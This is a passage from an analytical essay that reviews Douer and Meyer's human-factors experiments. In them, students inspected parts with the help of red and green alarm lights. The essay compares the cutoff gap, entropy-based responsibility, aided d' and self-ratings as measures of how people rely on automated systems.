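| Better | Green | 30% | 10% | 0.76 |

If students had only moved their cutoffs, d' should have stayed near 1 under each light. Copying the light on some parts would lower d', but so would imprecise perception, cutoffs that vary from part to part, or averaging the rates of students with different cutoffs. A block of trials without the light would have helped separate these causes.

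The entropy formula gives a responsibility of 61% when applied to the average rates for the better system, but the students' individual scores averaged 49%. Small samples lower individual scores slightly, but not by 12 points, so some students must have followed the light far more closely than others. A gap of 1.8 may therefore describe few of them well.

### A system that sounds for most parts

The second experiment tested what happens when a system's threshold does not suit its user. Thirty new students, all with a d' of 1, worked with two systems that both had a d' of 2.3. One was the better system from the first experiment, whose threshold matched the students' payoffs. The other was the alarm-prone system, whose red light was right 51% of the time and green light 99% of the time.

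| | Matched system | Alarm-prone system |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Optimal gap | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Observed cutoffs (red, green) | −1, 1 | −0.1, 0.6 |
| Optimal cutoffs (red, green) | −1.95, 1.95 | −0.4, 4.6 |
| Measured responsibility | 43% | 85% |
| Theoretical responsibility | 12% | 73% |
| Observed aided d' | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Best possible aided d' | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Students used the alarm-prone system much worse than the other system when judged by the cutoff gap, which fell 4.3 short of the optimum instead of 1.9. But they used it better when judged by responsibility, which differed from the prediction by 12 points instead of 31.

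Douer and Meyer explain the conflict by looking at each cutoff separately. With the alarm-prone system, nearly all of the error was in the green-light cutoff, which was 4 standard deviations too low. But green appeared on only about 20% of parts, and on the other 80% the students' cutoff was within 0.3 of the ideal, so they call the gap misleading for this system.

We can check this by weighting each error by how often its light appears. For the alarm-prone system, the average error is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.04. In an earlier draft of their paper, Douer and Meyer recommend this figure and contrast it with the seemingly large 4.3, but 4.3 is the sum of the two errors, not an average. The comparable average for the matched system is 0.95. Weighting by frequency therefore removes most of the difference between the two systems, though the alarm-prone system still has a slightly larger average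 error.

The shape of the entropy curve explains the rest. Entropy is very sensitive to small changes in probability when an answer is almost certain, but hardly changes when the answer is close to a coin toss. Under a red light from the matched system, the ideal inspector rejects 98% of parts and one who uses the students' average cutoff rejects 89%, which raises the uncertainty from 0.14 to 0.50 bits. Under a red light from the alarm-prone system, the inspectors reject 65% and 54%. This is a slightly larger change in behaviour, but the uncertainty rises only from 0.93 to 1.00 bits.

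So the students' responsibility was close to the prediction partly because errors of that kind barely change the score. The green-light error was also more harmful than its rarity suggests. The next table shows what happens when an inspector with a d' of 1 makes one or both of the students' average errors.

| Cutoffs with the alarm-prone system | Responsibility | Expected points from 50 parts |
|---|---|---|
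| Both ideal | 73% | 20.9 |
| Only the red cutoff wrong (−0.1) | 80% | 20.0 |
| Only the green cutoff wrong (0.6) | 86% | 18.2 |
| Both wrong | 91% | 17.2 |

The green-light error raises responsibility more than the red-light error does, and it loses about three times as many points. Someone with a green cutoff of 0.6 rejects about 14% of the parts the system has cleared, nearly all of them intact. Raising that cutoff to 2 would prevent almost all of this loss, and raising it further to 4.6 would make little difference. Most of the 4-point error in the cutoff is therefore irrelevant, as Douer and Meyer suggest, but the part below 2 matters more than the red-light error.

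### Could anyone have reached a gap of 5.0?

Students had no way of learning that the best cutoff for a green light was 4.6. In the 50 practice parts they would have seen about 11 green lights, probably all correct, which is too few to establish that the light is right 99% of the time. One common way to estimate a rate from a few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An inspector who did so would put the odds that a green light is right at 12 to 1, and the best cutoff for those odds is about 2.1. By the end of the scored block, that cutoff would have risen to about 2.7. A sensible learner would therefore have seemed to trust the system far too little when compared with an inspector who knew its exact error rates.

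The measurement method is a second obstacle. Hardly any student would have seen a defective part under green in the scored block, so the log-linear correction would have capped the measured cutoff at about 0.85. An ideal inspector's measured gap would have been about 1.3 with the alarm-prone system and 2.9 with the matched one. The students' gaps were smaller than these by 0.6 and 0.9, respectively.

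By that calculation, the gap and responsibility no longer conflict, because both show the larger error with the matched system. This assumes the log-linear correction, but any method has to fill in a hit rate that most students never had the chance to produce, so the observed 0.6 is weak evidence that students under-relied on the green light by 4 standard deviations.

### How far each score could have moved

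Whether a responsibility of 85% is close to a prediction of 73% depends on what a student who ignored the light would have scored. The next table gives that score, calculated for an inspector who keeps one cutoff at the midpoint, and shows what fraction of the distance from that score to the ideal the students covered.

| Inspector's d' | System | Ignores the light | Measured | Ideal | Distance covered |
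|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaker | 99% | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| 1 | Better, first experiment | 94% | 46% | 12% | 59% |
| 2.3 | Weaker | 94% | 85% | 87% | 129% |
| 2.3 | Better | 77% | 60% | 47% | 57% |
| 1 | Better, second experiment | 94% | 43% | 12% | 62% |
| 1 | Alarm-prone | 98% | 85% | 73% | 52% |

The distance between ignoring the light and using it perfectly is 25 points with the alarm-prone system and 82 points with the matched system. The same students covered about half of the first distance and 62% of the second. Their error was smaller with the alarm-prone system (12 points, compared with 31) mainly because there was less room for error.

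The aided d' supports this reading, since it suggests that students used the alarm-prone system less well than the matched one. With the alarm-prone system they reached 1.0, no better than they should have managed from the lengths alone, although the best possible figure was 1.4. With the matched system they reached 2.0 out of a possible 2.3.

The skilled inspectors with the weaker system are a similar case. Their score was within 2 points of the prediction, but someone who never looked at the light would have been only 7 points away from it. The 129% in the table means little, because an error of a point or two changes the percentage a lot when the whole range is 7 points.

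### What the students thought they had contributed

Douer and Meyer calculated subjective responsibility, again on a scale from 1 to 7, by averaging three ratings: how much students had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on the system more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without it.

| Inspector's d' | System | Subjective responsibility | Measured responsibility | Observed gap |
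|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaker | 4.3 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 1 | Better, first experiment | 2.5 | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | Weaker | 4.9 | 85% | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | Better | 3.9 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 1 | Better, second experiment | 2.3 | 43% | 2.0 |
| 1 | Alarm-prone | 4.2 | 85% | 0.7 |

Across the six averages, the students' ratings of their own responsibility correlate with measured responsibility at r = 0.94 and with the raw cutoff gap, calculated from the same table, at r = −0.95. The ratings therefore give no reason to prefer responsibility to the gap. Douer and Meyer infer from the first correlation that people judged their own contribution quite accurately, but six averages are very few, and each student is counted in two of them. A correlation between group averages also does not show that students who contributed more than others in their group knew it.

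When people rate how much they contributed, they may judge largely by how good they think the system is. In the second experiment, Douer and Meyer used mediation analysis to trace how the choice of system affected subjective responsibility. About three quarters of the indirect effect ran through the students' opinion of the system's ability, and less than a quarter through their measured responsibility.

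The students rated the matched system's ability at 5.9 and the alarm-prone system's at 3.6, although both had a d' of 2.3. The difference makes sense if they judged each system by how often its light was right, which was on 87.5% of parts for the matched system and 61% for the alarm-prone one. The weaker system in the first experiment, with a d' of 1, was right on 69% and received a rating of 3.9.

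These ratings are the closest thing to a trust question in either experiment, and they agree with the observed gaps. Students rated the alarm-prone system much lower and moved their cutoffs much less when using it. The gap of 0.7 was a fair sign of their opinion, and was misleading only when compared with the optimum of 5.0 to judge how well they were using the system.

People who watch someone make decisions can judge that person's contribution differently than the person does. In Douer and Meyer's 2022 experiment, one student did the task while another watched, and both rated the first student's contribution. Those doing the task gave themselves 4.5 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one, while the observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1. Although the observers had seen every light and click, their ratings differed less between the two systems.

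The comparison with other people is less clear in the earlier experiments, where students also rated whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In an early draft of their paper, Douer and Meyer report that students held another person more responsible than themselves. In a later version, they compare standardised scores instead and conclude that the ratings were similar. The later conclusion is safer, because "responsible" in that question could mean either having a duty or making a contribution, so its raw scores can't be compared with answers about using the light.

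### Is responsibility the better measure of trust?

Douer and Meyer recommend responsibility as a new measure of "user trust and involvement". They like that it accounts for how often each light appears and gives a single number that is easy to interpret. They also report that theoretical and measured responsibility correlate at 0.98 across the six averages. For the gap, the correlation calculated from their figures is 0.36.

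That apparently decisive advantage comes from one condition, the alarm-prone system. Without it, the correlation between optimal and observed gaps rises to 0.995. A correlation also doesn't reflect errors that follow a regular pattern. Measured responsibility rose by only about 0.6 points for every point of increase that theory predicted, so the correlation could reach 0.98 even though one group was 34 points off.

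Responsibility is more practical for alarm-prone systems because researchers can calculate it even when no defective parts appear under green. Many safety alarms rarely miss anything, so the cutoff gap will often be hard to estimate for the systems that matter most. Responsibility is also the better measure of how far a person's decisions can be predicted from the alarm.

Responsibility does not measure trust by itself. In the second experiment, an ideal user who judged both systems correctly would have a responsibility of 12% with one and 73% with the other, because the systems' thresholds differ. Reading the 73% as distrust would be the same kind of mistake as reading a skilled inspector's narrow cutoff gap as distrust. To judge from either measure whether a person gives a system too little weight, we need to know what an ideal user would do. For responsibility, we also need to know what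 someone who ignored the system would score.

The setting limits both measures. The participants were students, mostly engineers, who judged rectangles and learned after every click whether they were right, feedback that few real operators get. Douer and Meyer later wrote that they computed responsibility only from trials after learning had subsided. The order in which students used the systems made no significant difference to their responsibility, which is consistent with learning having subsided, but no one could have learned from 50 practice parts how reliable the alarm-prone system's green light was.

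Defects were also common, because Douer and Meyer wanted stable rates from a short experiment. They expect that when signals are rare, people will become complacent, rely on the alarm to detect them and contribute less. But if only one part in a hundred were defective, an ideal user's responsibility with the better system would rise from 12% to 75%. An experiment with rare defects would therefore be a harder test of the theory than either of these experiments.

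Neither experiment varied trust separately from the system itself. Students' opinion of a system changed only when its accuracy or threshold also changed, and that change would have led even an inspector with no feelings about the system to behave differently. To find out which measure tracks trust, researchers could give two groups the same system but tell one group it is more accurate than it is. Both groups would then have the same optimal gap and theoretical responsibility, so a difference in either measure would have to come from what they believed about the system.
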